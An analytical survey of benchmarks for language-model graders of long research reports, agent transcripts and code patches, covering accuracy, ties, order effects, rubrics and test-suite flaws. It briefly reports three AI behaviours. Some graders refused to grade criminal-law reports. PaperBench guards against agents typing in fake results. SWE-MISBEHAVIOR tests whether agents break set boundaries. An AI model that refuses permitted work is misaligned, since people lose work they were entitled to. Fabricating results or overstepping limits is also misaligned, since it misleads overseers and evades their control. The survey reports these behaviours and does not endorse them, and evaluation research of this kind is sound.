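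A grader also has to judge whether the report answers the question. ScholarQA-CS2, a benchmark of computer science questions, breaks this and the other demands into separate measures. Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, describe four:

- Answer recall is the share of the necessary points that the report covers.
- Answer relevance is the share of paragraphs that directly address the question.
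- Citation recall is the share of claims that their citations fully support.
- Citation precision is the share of citations that at least partly support the claims they accompany.

The overall score is the mean of the four measures, so a report that covers only 40% of the necessary points but is otherwise perfect would score 85%. None of the measures checks whether one section contradicts another.

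### Results on LongJudgeBench

LongJudgeBench tests graders on several kinds of long work, using 1,944 instances that average about 9,250 tokens. Chen and colleagues ran eight models on it, counting Qwen3-32B with and without reasoning as two. Each model graded in four ways: with no aids, with a rubric, with reference material such as an expert's answer, and with both.

Average accuracy over the 32 combinations was 56.4%, and only 12 combinations exceeded 60%. The best was Qwen3-Max with reference material, at 67.4%. The table shows the eight models' average accuracy for each kind of work.

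| Material | No aids | Rubric | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese research reports (DR-Bench) | 55% | 71% | 63% |
| Research reports in Chinese and English (RealDR) | 42% | 48% | 42% |
| Scientific surveys, structure | 55% | 62% | 61% |
| Scientific surveys, content | 58% | 49% | 54% |
| Clinical reviews, insight | 52% | 48% | 50% |
| Creative writing | 58% | 58% | – |
| Long reasoning, correct or incorrect (Verify) | 55% | 55% | 82% |

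Reference material raised graders' average accuracy from 52.6% to 58.7% on the datasets where it was available, but about three-quarters of that gain came from Verify, where the grader decides whether an answer matches a known correct one. Without the reference, the grader has to solve the problem itself. On research reports and surveys, references sometimes helped and sometimes hurt.

Rubrics had their largest effect on DR-Bench, where three experts had scored each report for comprehensiveness, insight, instruction-following and readability. An instruction to judge only "overall quality" doesn't specify how much each of these matters. Rubrics lowered accuracy on the content of surveys and the insight of clinical reviews. Graders given both a rubric and a reference did slightly worse on average than graders given only the reference.

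Scores on RealDR were low partly because its experts judged each document's logical structure, presentation and freedom from bias, and didn't check its facts exhaustively. A grader with no rubric might reasonably prefer a plain but accurate report that the experts marked down for its layout. The documents also have tables and figures, which a grader can't assess from the text alone.

A stronger general model wasn't necessarily a better grader. GPT-5.2 was the most accurate on Verify without a reference (71%) but reached only 33% on survey content. Turning on reasoning lowered Qwen3-32B's overall average from 57.6% to 52.5%, although it improved its results on RealDR and creative writing.

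### Ties and missing verdicts

The scoring rules can produce an accuracy of 42% even if graders don't tend to prefer the worse report. On most of these datasets, a grader that gives two reports equal scores is marked correct only if the experts also tied. The experts rarely tie, because their scores are averages of several weighted ratings.

Suppose a grader calls 20% of pairs ties and is right on 70% of the rest. Its accuracy is 0.80 × 0.70 = 56%, about the average on LongJudgeBench. If it broke its ties by flipping a coin, it would score 66%, even though it would be no better at judging the reports.

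GPT-4o mini's results on DR-Bench show how large the effect can be. With no aids, its accuracy was 38%, but its rank correlation with the experts (Kendall's tau) was +0.23. Tau is positive when a grader puts more pairs in the experts' order than in the reverse order. With no ties, it equals 2 × accuracy − 1, so an accuracy of 38% would give −0.24. Ties or missing scores on roughly four pairs in ten would explain both numbers.

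With a rubric, GPT-4o mini's accuracy on the same reports rose to 69%, but its correlation only to +0.28. Much of the rubric's apparent benefit therefore probably came from finer scores, since combining several ratings produces fewer ties than a single mark out of ten. Across all eight models, the rubric raised accuracy on DR-Bench by 16 points, but the correlation only from 0.28 to 0.33.

Chen and colleagues also count a missing verdict as wrong. Some verdicts were missing because the prompt exceeded the model's context window, especially when it contained the reports, a reference and a rubric. Others were missing because some models refused to grade reports about criminal law for safety reasons. These failures occurred mainly in a few combinations of model, dataset and prompt, so they affect some results far more than others.

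With both a rubric and a reference, GPT-5.2 had an accuracy of only 15% on the structure of surveys, but its correlation with the experts was close to zero (−0.03). A grader that reversed the experts' order would have a strongly negative correlation, so GPT-5.2 must have given ties or no usable verdict on most pairs. GPT-4o mini's low score on the content of surveys, when it was given a reference, did come from ranking them in roughly the opposite order to the experts (a correlation of −0.51).

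### Changing the order

Graders often reversed their preference when the two texts swapped places. On creative writing, Kimi-K2.6 changed its preference in 11% of pairs, DeepSeek-V4-Flash in 62% and GPT-4o mini in 79%. On clinical reviews, the rates ranged from 21% to 56%.

A grader scores 50% on the pairs where it changes its mind. If these are a share i of all pairs and it is right on a share a of the others, its accuracy is:

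accuracy = i/2 + (1 − i)a

Ignoring ties and missing verdicts, this formula implies that DeepSeek, which had 58% accuracy on creative writing, was right on about 72% of the pairs where it chose the same response in both orders. For Kimi, which had 56% accuracy, the corresponding figure is about 57%. Kimi was much less sensitive to order, but its consistent choices matched the experts' less often. Running both orders and discarding contradictory verdicts would make DeepSeek considerably more reliable, but would leave most pairs undecided.

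### Accuracy in the longest quarter

Chen and colleagues split each dataset into four equal groups by length and compared the accuracy of four of the stronger models, without aids, across the groups. Accuracy generally declined from the shortest group to the longest on RealDR, the scientific surveys and Verify, but showed no clear decline on DR-Bench, creative writing or clinical reviews.

The decline on surveys may come from which surveys the graders compared. Each topic has one survey written by people, averaging about 23,400 tokens, and three written by automated systems. One of these systems is a simple baseline that averages 2,200 tokens, and the other two average 42,400 and 47,000. A pair's length is the average length of its two surveys, so the shortest group must consist mostly of pairs that include the baseline, and the longest group must include most of the comparisons between the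 two long automated surveys. Those two may be closer in quality, which would make them harder to rank at any length.

On Verify, the problems with long reasoning may also be harder, and the graders in this analysis had no reference answer. The lack of a trend on clinical reviews is also weak evidence, because that dataset has only 90 distinct comparisons. With about 22 in each group, the margin of error around 50% is 21 points, so a substantial decline could go unnoticed.

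### Broad reports that miss the question

Chen and colleagues describe a chemistry question that shows how a long report can mislead a grader. The user wanted to use Gaussian, a chemistry program, to simulate an external electric field around a single-atom catalyst. But the user didn't know how the molecule was oriented, which was a problem because a field's effect depends on its direction relative to the molecule.

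The report was about 12,000 tokens long. It explained Gaussian's commands for electric fields at length and discussed another simulation program, but had only a few sentences on the unknown orientation. Experts scored it 5.87 out of 10, while Qwen3-Max scored it 9.26.

To grade this report properly, a model has to recognise that orientation is the central problem, find the few sentences about it, judge whether they solve it, and give that judgement more weight than the thousands of accurate tokens on other matters. Averaging marks for separate qualities can hide a serious fault, but it couldn't fully explain this report's score of 9.26. If the score were the mean of four equally weighted marks, each would have to be at least 7 out of 10, including the mark for how well the report followed the request.

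In a second case, a user asked how to implement Streamable HTTP, a communication method that Anthropic had recently released. The 14,000-token report mostly described an older streaming feature in a different Anthropic product. Qwen3-Max confused the two and gave the report 8.85, while the experts gave it 5.37. The grader could have overrated a shorter report with the same confusion too, because the problem was a lack of knowledge.

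The scores alone don't prove that Qwen3-Max would choose the wrong report. It scored the report 3.39 points higher than the experts did in the first case and 3.48 points higher in the second. A grader that added the same 3.4 points to every report would still rank them as the experts did. We would need the scores of competing answers to the same questions to tell whether these reports gained an unfair advantage.

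### One planted fault in a long report

Expert preferences can show that a grader chose the wrong report, but not which fault it missed. *Time to REFLECT* introduces REFLECT, a test set of 472 pairs in which one version has a known fault. To create the fault, a model edited one step of an agent's run or one passage of its report. Two annotators then confirmed that the fault was present in the edited version and absent from the original. The fault is in the agent's reasoning in 140 pairs, its tool use in 132, and its final report in 200.

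Some of the planted faults would seriously mislead a reader. One reverses a recommendation about which traffic model to use in which conditions, and another changes "selenate" to "selenite", a different compound. Others are minor. In one pair, the only change is a grammatical error, "admit" instead of "admits".

In the main test, a grader scored each version separately and succeeded only if it gave the original a strictly higher score. Of the 14 graders, GPT-OSS-120B had the highest success rate on reasoning faults (45.7%), and GPT-5.3-Codex had the highest on tool use (54.5%) and reports (47.5%).

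A grader fails if it gives both versions the same score, so guessing would succeed less than 50% of the time. Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.1 70B both got 0% on the 140 reasoning faults. They almost certainly gave the two versions the same score in nearly every pair, because choosing different scores at random would have been right about half the time.

The published results don't separate ties from cases where the grader preferred the faulty version, so we can only put limits on how much ties affect the scores. For reports, the best grader failed on 52.5% of pairs. Giving half credit for ties would leave its score at 47.5% if none of those failures were ties and raise it to 73.75% if all of them were. The corresponding ranges are 46% to 73% for reasoning and 54.5% to 77% for tool use.

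Whether a tie should count as a failure depends on how the grader is used. Two equal scores don't help a developer catch the selenium error. But a developer choosing between the two reports would still be right half the time by picking at random, so counting every tie as a wrong choice understates the grader's value. An expert might also give a long report the same mark with or without one grammatical error.

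Rubrics improved results on reports here too, raising Gemini 3.1 Pro's score from 12.5% to 32.5% and Qwen3-32B's from 14.5% to 39.5%. As on DR-Bench, some of the gain may come from more possible scores, since the grader averages several ratings instead of giving one whole number out of ten.

### Looking at the edited passage

REFLECT also has a fine-grained version, in which the grader doesn't have to find the edited step or passage. The grader scores only that part, or the corresponding part of the original. When grading a step, it still reads all the earlier steps. The table gives the share of pairs in which the grader, using rubrics, scored the original higher.

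| Grader | Reasoning, whole run | Reasoning, one step | Whole report | One passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.7% | 20.0% | 14.5% | 34.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.0% | 21.4% | 39.5% | 45.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 37.1% | 55.7% | 38.0% | 55.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.1% | 55.4% | 32.5% | 56.9% |

All four graders improved, most by around 20 points or more. One likely reason is that a single bad passage has little effect on the score of a whole report, so a grader might detect the fault and still give the same rounded score. Another likely reason is that the grader no longer has to search for the fault.

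The gain would probably be smaller in practice, because a developer doesn't know in advance which passage is faulty. The grader would have to score every passage, and random differences among dozens of scores could hide the effect of one fault. Even when given the right passage, the best graders failed on more than 40% of pairs, and difficulty finding the fault in a long text can't explain those failures.

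Some faults are also easier to see in the whole document. Holistic grading was better at catching agents that summarised their findings without working out what they still needed to learn, and reports that drifted from the topic. A single passage can look relevant and well written even when the report as a whole doesn't answer the question. Fine-grained grading was better at catching omitted evidence, poor expression and repeated searches.

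The strongest results came from the more expensive pairwise tests, in which the grader compared the two versions directly and explained its reasoning before choosing. Direct comparison avoids ties between separate scores, but it also makes the test easier than comparing real reports, because the two versions differ only at the edit. Reports from different agents differ in almost every sentence, so the grader has to work out which differences matter.

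Scores fell when a grader had to pick the original out of a group with four to seven faulty versions. The original had to beat all of them, so a single tie counted as a failure. The drop was largest for agent runs, which are longer than reports.

### How often experts agree

Disagreement among experts limits how closely a grader can be expected to match them. Hwang and colleagues had experts compare reports from six systems on 200 computer science questions. Two experts judged each of 600 comparisons, and they agreed on 55.0%. The benchmark's grader, Gemini 2.5 Flash, agreed with the experts on 51.6%, and on 62.4% of the comparisons where the experts agreed with each other. With other models as the grader, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, overall agreement stayed between 51% and 57%.

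Ties affect agreement here too, because the experts could call two reports equal. Hwang and colleagues write that agreement rises to 82.9% with half credit for comparisons where only one expert declared a tie. But the experts disagreed on 45% of comparisons, so half credit could raise agreement from 55% to at most 77.5%. The published figure fits full credit, which would mean that only one expert declared a tie in about 28% of comparisons. The experts would then have preferred opposite reports in only about 17%.

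Hwang and colleagues also tested whether deeper expertise changes the result. In the near-expert test, four annotators each assessed reports on five questions in or near their own fields. In the deep-expert test, five annotators each wrote five questions on subjects they knew very well, often from their own research, and assessed the answers.

The grader agreed with the near-experts' preferences on 65.0% of 60 comparisons and with the deep experts' preferences on 57.3% of 75 comparisons. Hwang and colleagues conclude that the grader judges reports more like a researcher with general knowledge of the field than a specialist. This is plausible, since a specialist may know that a report omits an important paper or describes a method in an outdated way.

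However, the margin of error for the difference is at least 16 points, about twice the difference. The questions and one of the systems also changed between the tests, and the deep-expert test had an extra annotator. The result for answer relevance was the opposite. When annotators marked irrelevant passages themselves, the grader agreed with the deep experts more often (54.7% against 43.3%).

A follow-up looked at 151 cases in which the grader and an annotator disagreed about whether a passage was relevant. The annotators saw the grader's explanation, where one was available, and could keep their answer, switch to the grader's, or call the difference subjective. They kept their answer only about 15% to 17% of the time. Near-experts switched more often, while deep experts more often called the difference subjective. Many of the grader's apparent errors were therefore defensible, although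 a persuasive explanation may have led some annotators to give up a correct answer.

### Agreeing with experts more than they agree with each other

In *The Alien Space of Science*, Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.5 to compare reports that an automated research system had written about its own experiments. To check the grader, they recruited 50 people with graduate degrees and expertise in computer science or AI. Each person compared one of 10 pairs of reports, with five people judging each pair.

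GPT-5.5 matched 68% of the experts' individual judgements, while two experts who saw the same pair of reports agreed 58% of the time. It chose the same report as the majority of experts on eight of the ten pairs.

The grader could get this result without having better judgement than an expert. When two experts disagree, either one may have made an unusual choice. A grader that usually follows the common view rarely makes unusual choices, so it disagrees with experts less often. With five votes on each of 10 pairs and 58% agreement between experts, a grader that always sided with the majority would have matched between 72% and 78% of individual judgements. GPT-5.5 matched 68%.

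The sample is too small to establish that the grader agrees with experts more than experts agree with each other. The grader's 68% agreement rate has a 95% confidence interval of 54% to 80%, which includes the experts' 58%. Each person judged only one pair, so low agreement on a pair could mean that the pair was difficult or that its judges were unusual. If both the experts and GPT-5.5 favoured polished writing over sound experiments, they could agree and still choose the weaker report.

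### Why the published figures differ

Published figures for graders of research reports differ by tens of percentage points, even within one study. The table compares several of them.

| Test | What the grader has to decide | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ScholarQA-CS2, two similar systems | Which report an expert prefers, or a tie | 43% |
| REFLECT, whole report | Which version lacks one planted fault, with ties counted as failures | up to 47.5% |
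| ScholarQA-CS2, six systems | Which report an expert prefers, or a tie | 52% |
| REFLECT, one passage | The same, shown only the relevant passage | up to 57% |
| Reports on automated experiments | Which report an individual expert prefers | 68% |
| DR-Bench with a rubric | Which report has the higher average expert score | 71% |
| ScholarQA-CS2, citations | Whether a citation supports a claim | 75% |
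| ScholarQA-CS2, two very different systems | Which report an expert prefers, or a tie | 84% |

Hwang and colleagues got both figures, 43% and 84%, with the same grader and the same kind of judgement, and changed only which systems they included. Most graders and experts can see which report is better when one system is strong and the other is weak, but when both are strong the differences are small, and the experts themselves agree on only 55% of comparisons. A benchmark can therefore show high agreement because it includes one very poor system.

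Changing the question put to annotators has a similar effect. In the near-expert test, the grader's answer recall scores matched the annotators' overall preferences in 25.0% of comparisons. When the same annotators rated how well each report covered the subject, the same scores matched their ratings in 58.3%. The two figures differ because coverage was a poor guide to which report people preferred.

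Answers to narrow questions also depend less on taste. In the citation test, 15 researchers checked 80 claims using the same excerpts as the grader, and agreed with it on 75% of citations. When asked whether the citations supported every part of a claim, they agreed with the grader on 69% of claims. The grader was more lenient in 85% of the disagreements. A developer could correct for this leniency, but correcting for each expert's idea of a good report would be much harder.

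A grader can rank systems correctly on average and still be a poor guide to which of two reports a user should read, because averaging over many reports can hide errors on individual ones. Hwang and colleagues removed one of six systems, which the grader rated much higher than the experts did, and kept only comparisons on which the experts agreed. The grader then ranked the remaining five systems in the same order as the experts. But with all six systems included, its correlation with the experts was only 0.36 on individual comparisons where the experts agreed.

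These differences are large enough to outweigh any effect of length. A grader could score 84% on 10,000-token reports and 43% on 1,000-token answers just because the systems that wrote the long reports differed more in quality.

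## Grading code one requirement at a time

A grader can check each criterion of a rubric separately instead of giving one verdict on a long piece of work. This approach suits code because many requirements are concrete, for example, that a function exists or a script runs.

The method has four steps:

1. People or models write the criteria.
2. Software selects the files or steps that are relevant to each criterion.
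3. The grader decides whether the work meets each criterion.
4. A formula combines the verdicts into a score or a pass/fail decision.

Every step can introduce errors. Even if the grader answers every question correctly, the result will be wrong if the rubric leaves out an important requirement.

### How PaperBench grades a repository

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) grades attempts at reproducing machine-learning research one requirement at a time. An agent receives a paper and has to write a code repository that repeats its experiments. The benchmark covers 20 papers. The researchers wrote each rubric with one of the paper's original authors, which took several weeks per paper.

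Each rubric is a tree in which broad goals divide into narrower ones until each remaining requirement is small enough for an expert to check in under 15 minutes. The rubrics contain 8,316 of these final requirements, from 69 to 1,963 per paper. The grader scores each one 0 or 1, and every broader goal gets the weighted average of the scores below it. If a goal has one part with a weight of 3 and a score of 50%, and another with a weight of 1 and a score of 100%, the goal scores (3 × 50% + 1 × 100%) / 4 = 62.5%.

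The criteria cover three kinds of requirement:

- Code development criteria ask whether the source code correctly implements something.
- Execution criteria ask whether a step actually ran.
- Result match criteria ask whether the outputs agree with the paper's findings.

Before grading, software runs the agent's main script on a clean machine, which helps separate real results from numbers the agent typed in. The grader sees the log of this run for execution criteria. For result match criteria, it also sees the output files, but not the source code.

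If the relevant files don't all fit in the prompt, a model ranks them by relevance using only their names and folders. The grader then reads at most ten files, but its instructions say that it has all of them and should treat anything missing as a failure. If the ranking leaves out the file that meets a criterion, the grader will probably mark that criterion as unmet.

Grading one repository takes about 50 million input tokens. Each paper has 416 criteria on average, so this is roughly 120,000 tokens per criterion. Grading the criteria separately makes each question narrower, but the prompts are still long because each one includes the research paper as well as the selected files.

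### Testing the PaperBench grader

To test the grader, Starace and colleagues built JudgeEval, a set of attempts at five papers. They wrote these attempts from scratch or adapted the original authors' code, then graded every criterion by hand. The table shows each model's F1 score and the cost of grading one attempt.

| Grader | Overall | Code development | Execution | Result match | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
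| GPT-4o mini | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.78 | $8 |
| GPT-4o | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.83 | $120 |
| o3-mini | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.94 | $66 |
| o1 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.88 | $830 |
| Random guess | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.46 | – |

Starace and colleagues chose o3-mini for their main results because it was nearly as accurate as o1 at less than a tenth of the cost. They estimate that an expert would take 12 hours per paper, or $1,200 at $100 an hour.

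All four models did best on result match criteria, where the grader can often compare a number in an output file with one in the paper. Code development was harder for most of them, because it is often impossible to tell whether code is correct without running it. This is a problem for PaperBench Code-Dev, a cheaper version of the benchmark (about $10 per paper to grade) that uses only the code development criteria, which o3-mini judges least accurately.

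The grader's error rate also seems to depend on the quality of the work. In the main experiment, an agent running on o3-mini earned 5.1% of the available credit for code development. If the grader had wrongly accepted 20% of unmet criteria, that agent would have scored around 20% even with no working code. The grader must have rejected nearly all unmet criteria in very incomplete submissions. Its mistakes on JudgeEval may come mainly from code that is nearly right, which would make them more common as agents improve.

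### Checking criteria on reports and coding transcripts

RuVerBench tests the same kind of judgement with newer models. Peng and colleagues had 18 models check its 2,458 criteria one at a time. Of these, 1,615 apply to research reports, which average 7,100 tokens, and 843 apply to coding agents' transcripts, which average 49,400 tokens. The table shows balanced accuracy for some of the models and for the two groups of people who labelled the data.

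| Grader | Reports | Coding transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.7% | 86.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 92.2% | 84.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7% | 85.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4% | 89.4% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 89.3% | 70.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.6% | 61.7% |
| Hired annotators | 95.4% | 94.8% |
| Internal annotators | 93.6% | 86.2% |

The best models appear to match the average of the two human groups, which is 94.5% on reports and 90.5% on transcripts. But the two groups differed widely on transcripts, where the hired annotators beat GPT-5.4 by more than five points and the internal group scored below it.

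The human scores are probably also too high. Peng and colleagues reviewed the labels only where the two groups disagreed, so a mistake both groups made counted as correct for both.

A grader with 89.4% balanced accuracy can still raise many false alarms. The agents met 698 of the 843 coding criteria and failed 145. If GPT-5.4 were right on 89.4% of each group, it would correctly flag about 130 failures but wrongly flag 74 criteria that the agents had met, so more than a third of its flags would be wrong.

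On reports, logic and facts were harder for models to check than format and numbers. On transcripts, the median model scored about 76% on criteria about tool use and project rules, and 81% on criteria about planning and the task itself. This pattern doesn't hold for the strongest models. GPT-5.4's lowest score was on task criteria (86.4%), and Gemini's highest was on tool use (90.3%).

The category scores on transcripts are imprecise because planning and tool use have only about 90 criteria each. If failures are equally common in every category, these two have about 16 failures each, and changing the verdict on one failure would move the category score by three points and the overall score by 0.8.

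*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a test of whether coding agents stay within set boundaries, also found large differences between kinds of criteria. Three models checked a sample of 200 human-labelled instances. The models agreed strongly with people on whether the agent had read the right files, kept its environment intact and avoided exhausting resources. They struggled to judge whether it had followed its instructions, which requires tracking every action in a long log and working out what the actions did together. The logs are presumably about the same length for every check, so length alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

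### Length and the gap between domains

Peng and colleagues suggest that graders generally score lower on coding transcripts partly because of the amount of information in them, but the graders' prompts and the criteria also differ between the coding and report parts of the test. The coding criteria come mostly from explicit instructions, such as a project's rules, while the report criteria concern whether a report covers particular content.

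Wrong labels also distort balanced accuracy more when one outcome is rare. Agents met 83% of the coding criteria, while reports met 39% of theirs. If 3% of the labels in each part were wrong, a perfect grader would have a measured balanced accuracy of 96.7% on reports and 92.3% on transcripts. That 4.4-point difference is nearly as large as the 5.3-point gap between the best scores in the two parts.

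Peng and colleagues don't report how accuracy changes with length within either part. That comparison would be more informative because the kind of criterion, the prompt and the mix of labels would vary less. Their transcripts have up to 180 turns, so lengths may vary enough for this analysis, although the small number of failures would limit its precision.

### Loose and strict readings of a criterion

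Peng and colleagues found two main types of mistake among the strongest models. In one, the grader accepted partial evidence as if it met the whole criterion. For example, one coding rule required the agent to read a file before editing it. The agent created a file and then edited it without reading it, but Gemini passed the run on the assumption that the agent already had the file's contents.

In other cases, a grader added its own requirement. One criterion required a report to present a filter for copied code as a way to reduce a risk. The report described the filter, but Claude Opus 4.7 marked the criterion unmet because the report didn't explicitly call the filter a necessary measure.

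GPT-5.4 was strict when it checked coding transcripts, often treating optional conditions as compulsory, but lenient with reports, where it accepted near-matches. A developer therefore can't assume that a grader will make the same kind of mistake on code as it did on reports.

Prompt wording also changed how strict a grader was. On transcripts, telling the grader to accept only explicit and complete evidence raised Qwen3.5-27B's balanced accuracy by 11.8 points but lowered Kimi K2.6's by 9.2.

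The top three models usually made different mistakes. On average, two of them shared only 16.1% of their errors on reports and 20.6% on transcripts. If these figures are the errors made by both models as a share of the errors made by either, and both models make equally many, then about 28% of one model's errors on reports and 34% on transcripts were also made by the other. Judging by the models' balanced accuracy, those shares would be only about 7% and 13% if the errors were independent. Peng and colleagues attribute most errors to the individual models rather than to the difficulty of the criteria, but some criteria are evidently hard for all three.

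### Several criteria per call

When a grader checks criteria one at a time, it rereads the whole transcript for each one. With 40 criteria and an average transcript, this takes nearly two million tokens. Checking five criteria per call would reduce this to about 400,000.

Peng and colleagues tested grading several criteria in one call, using six models on a fifth of RuVerBench. On reports, the change in balanced accuracy ranged from a loss of 6.5 points to a gain of 2.3. On coding transcripts, every model lost accuracy when a call contained four or five criteria, often by more than ten points. One likely reason is that the evidence for each criterion is spread across many steps, so the grader has to go through the transcript several times in a single answer.

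The exact losses are less reliable. A fifth of the coding data has only about 29 failed criteria, and these are divided among four categories. GPT-OSS-120B gained 6.6 points with three criteria per call but lost 15.4 with four. GLM-5.1 lost 35.4 points with five, which would take its score on the full test from 80.8% to about 45%, below chance. Formatting may also have contributed to the losses, because the software assigns random verdicts when it can't read an answer, and one unreadable answer to a batched call affects every criterion in that call.

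Starace and colleagues tried a similar shortcut with PaperBench. They merged all the criteria below a certain level of the tree into one larger requirement, which the grader scored anywhere from 0 to 1. Cutting the tree at the third level made grading ten times cheaper, and the final score was close to the one from the full rubric. But they tested this on a single submission, and they saw the grader perform badly on others.

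### Several votes per criterion

A grader may give different verdicts when it checks the same criterion twice. Developers can reduce this randomness by running each check several times and taking the majority verdict.

If the grader is right with probability p on each vote, and the votes are independent, the majority of three is right with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p). For p = 0.9, this is 0.729 + 0.243 = 97.2%. But for p = 0.4, it is 35.2%, so voting makes the grader more likely to be wrong on criteria it usually gets wrong.

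On coding transcripts, three votes raised balanced accuracy by 0.4 to 3.3 points. Most of the benefit came from the first three to five votes. On reports, the gains were at most 1.2 points.

On transcripts, GPT-OSS-120B gained 0.6 points with three votes but lost 3.6 with nine. Over nine runs, it was usually right on 80.2% of the coding criteria and usually wrong on the other 19.8%. A single vote was right on 10.5% of the criteria it usually got wrong, while a majority of nine was never right on them. That last result follows from how Peng and colleagues defined the group, but it shows that the score fell because voting removed the occasional lucky answer.

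### Adding up 40 verdicts

The effect of the remaining errors depends on how the developer combines the verdicts. Suppose a rubric has 40 equally weighted criteria, and the grader is right on each with probability 0.9, whether or not the work meets it. If t is the share of criteria that the work truly meets, its expected score is:

0.9t + 0.1(1 − t) = 0.1 + 0.8t

A perfect product scores 90% on average, and one that meets no criteria scores 10%. If the errors are independent, the standard error of the score is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 40) = 0.047, or nearly five percentage points.

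Averaging therefore shrinks the differences between products but, on average, keeps the products in the right order. If one product meets 80% of the criteria and another meets 70%, their expected scores are 74% and 66%. The standard error of the difference is 6.7 points, so the grader will rank the better product first about 88% of the time.

A developer may instead accept a product only if the grader passes every criterion. The chance of accepting a perfect product is then 0.9⁴⁰, or 1.5%. For a perfect product to pass 90% of the time, the grader would have to be right on 99.7% of criteria. Even with a majority vote of three independent grades on each criterion, a perfect product would pass only 32% of the time.

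The developer could relax the rule and accept any product that passes at least 34 of the 40 checks. The table compares the three approaches.

| What the product truly meets | Average score | Accepted if all 40 must pass | Accepted if at least 34 must pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 of 40 | 90% | 1.5% | 90% |
| 39 of 40 | 88% | 0.2% | 82% |
| 30 of 40 | 70% | almost never | under 0.1% |

The relaxed rule accepts most perfect products and rejects poor ones, but it can barely distinguish a perfect product from one that misses a single requirement. This matters if the missed requirement is critical, such as not deleting the user's data. It would be safer to check such a requirement separately, with a more accurate method, than to count it as one of 40.

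Weights can also make an average less reliable. If one criterion carries a quarter of the total weight and the other 39 share the rest equally, the standard error rises from 4.7 points to 8.3.

### When errors are shared

These calculations assume that the grader's errors are independent, but a single misunderstanding can affect many criteria. PaperBench grades each criterion in a separate call, but every call includes the repository's documentation. If the documentation wrongly states that a method works, the grader may accept several criteria that depend on that method.

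Let ρ be the correlation between the errors on any two criteria. For a product that meets all n criteria, or none of them, the standard error of the average becomes:

√[0.9 × 0.1 × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n]

With 40 criteria, a correlation of only 0.1 raises the standard error from 4.7 points to 10.5. The 40 checks then give about as much information as eight independent ones. Adding more criteria barely helps, because the standard error can't fall below 9.5 points.

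Shared errors have the opposite effect when every criterion must pass. In the extreme case where the grader gets either all 40 criteria right or all 40 wrong, it accepts 90% of perfect products instead of 1.5%. But it also accepts 10% of products that meet none of the criteria, which would almost never happen with independent errors.

### Test suites as graders

Programmers have long used automated tests to split a judgement about code into yes/no checks. Each problem in SWE-bench has tests that fail on the original code and should pass after a correct fix, and others that check whether existing features still work. A patch must pass all of them. This rule is practical because a test, unlike a model grader, usually gives the same result each time. Grading errors come mainly from the choice of what to test.

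OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examined this issue in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems that engineers had already screened for unfair tests. OpenAI audited the 138 problems that its o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. OpenAI found serious flaws in 59.4% of these problems (about 82).

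Most of these flaws would make the tests reject correct code. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that the problem description didn't mention. One set of tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, so any fix that gave the function another name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for extra features. One problem described a single bug in a mathematical function, but its tests also covered two others.

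The 82 problems are 16% of the full set. The true share of flawed problems may be higher, because OpenAI audited only problems that o3 often failed. The audit is therefore good at finding tests that are too strict but poor at finding tests that are too lenient, since a model would usually pass those.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation after a second audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that model-driven agents and a researcher found 27.4% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks broken, while human engineers found 34.1% broken. A separate audit in the forum post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* classified 15% to 24% of the tasks as unsolvable.

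The second OpenAI audit also found tests that were too lenient. In 9.4% of all tasks, this was the main flaw engineers chose most often, compared with 4.1% in the agent-assisted review. The best models now pass 80.3% of the benchmark. If about 30% of tasks are broken, sound tasks can contribute at most about 70 points to that score, so at least ten or so must come from broken ones. Some of those passes may be incomplete fixes that the tests missed, and others may be correct fixes that happened to match an unstated requirement. A model may also have seen the original fix in training, as OpenAI found with SWE-bench Verified.

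### Patches that pass tests but fail review

Code can also pass well-designed tests and still be unsuitable for use. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of open-source projects reviewed 296 patches by AI agents, 265 of which had passed the SWE-bench tests. The maintainers decided whether they would add each patch to the project, without knowing whether a person or a model had written it.

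The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them. METR adjusted for this by dividing each model's approval rate by 68%. After the adjustment, the maintainers' scores were still 24 points lower than the test scores on average, and METR estimates that the maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests.

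The maintainers rejected some patches for poor style or ignoring the project's standards, some for breaking other code, and some for not fixing the original problem. The tests were wrong about only some of these patches. A patch that behaves correctly but has untidy code should pass a test of behaviour, even though a maintainer may reasonably ask for changes.

METR found little sign of tests rejecting good patches. Maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and would have accepted a patch for only one of those problems. This doesn't contradict OpenAI's audit, because with 27 problems the true share could plausibly be as high as 19%, and because a flawed test wrongly rejects a patch only when the patch is otherwise good.

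The gap may be smaller for agents that can respond to reviewers, as human programmers usually do. The agents in the study had only one attempt, and the newest was Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers also couldn't run the projects' usual automated checks.

A model grader can catch some of the bad patches that tests let through. The survey *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes an experiment on 115 patches for 48 bugs in Google's internal code. Every patch had made a failing test pass. A model drafted a rubric for each bug, developers refined it, and another model used it to judge each patch as valid or invalid.

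On the 70% of patches where the human raters all agreed, the grader's precision was 0.80 and its recall was 0.94. When it rejected a patch, it was right 94% of the time. These figures imply that a little over half of the patches were invalid even though they had passed the test, and that the grader caught about 80% of the invalid ones. That is a useful improvement on tests alone, but the evidence comes from about 81 patches for one type of bug. On the patches where the raters disagreed, kappa fell from 0.75 to 0.57.

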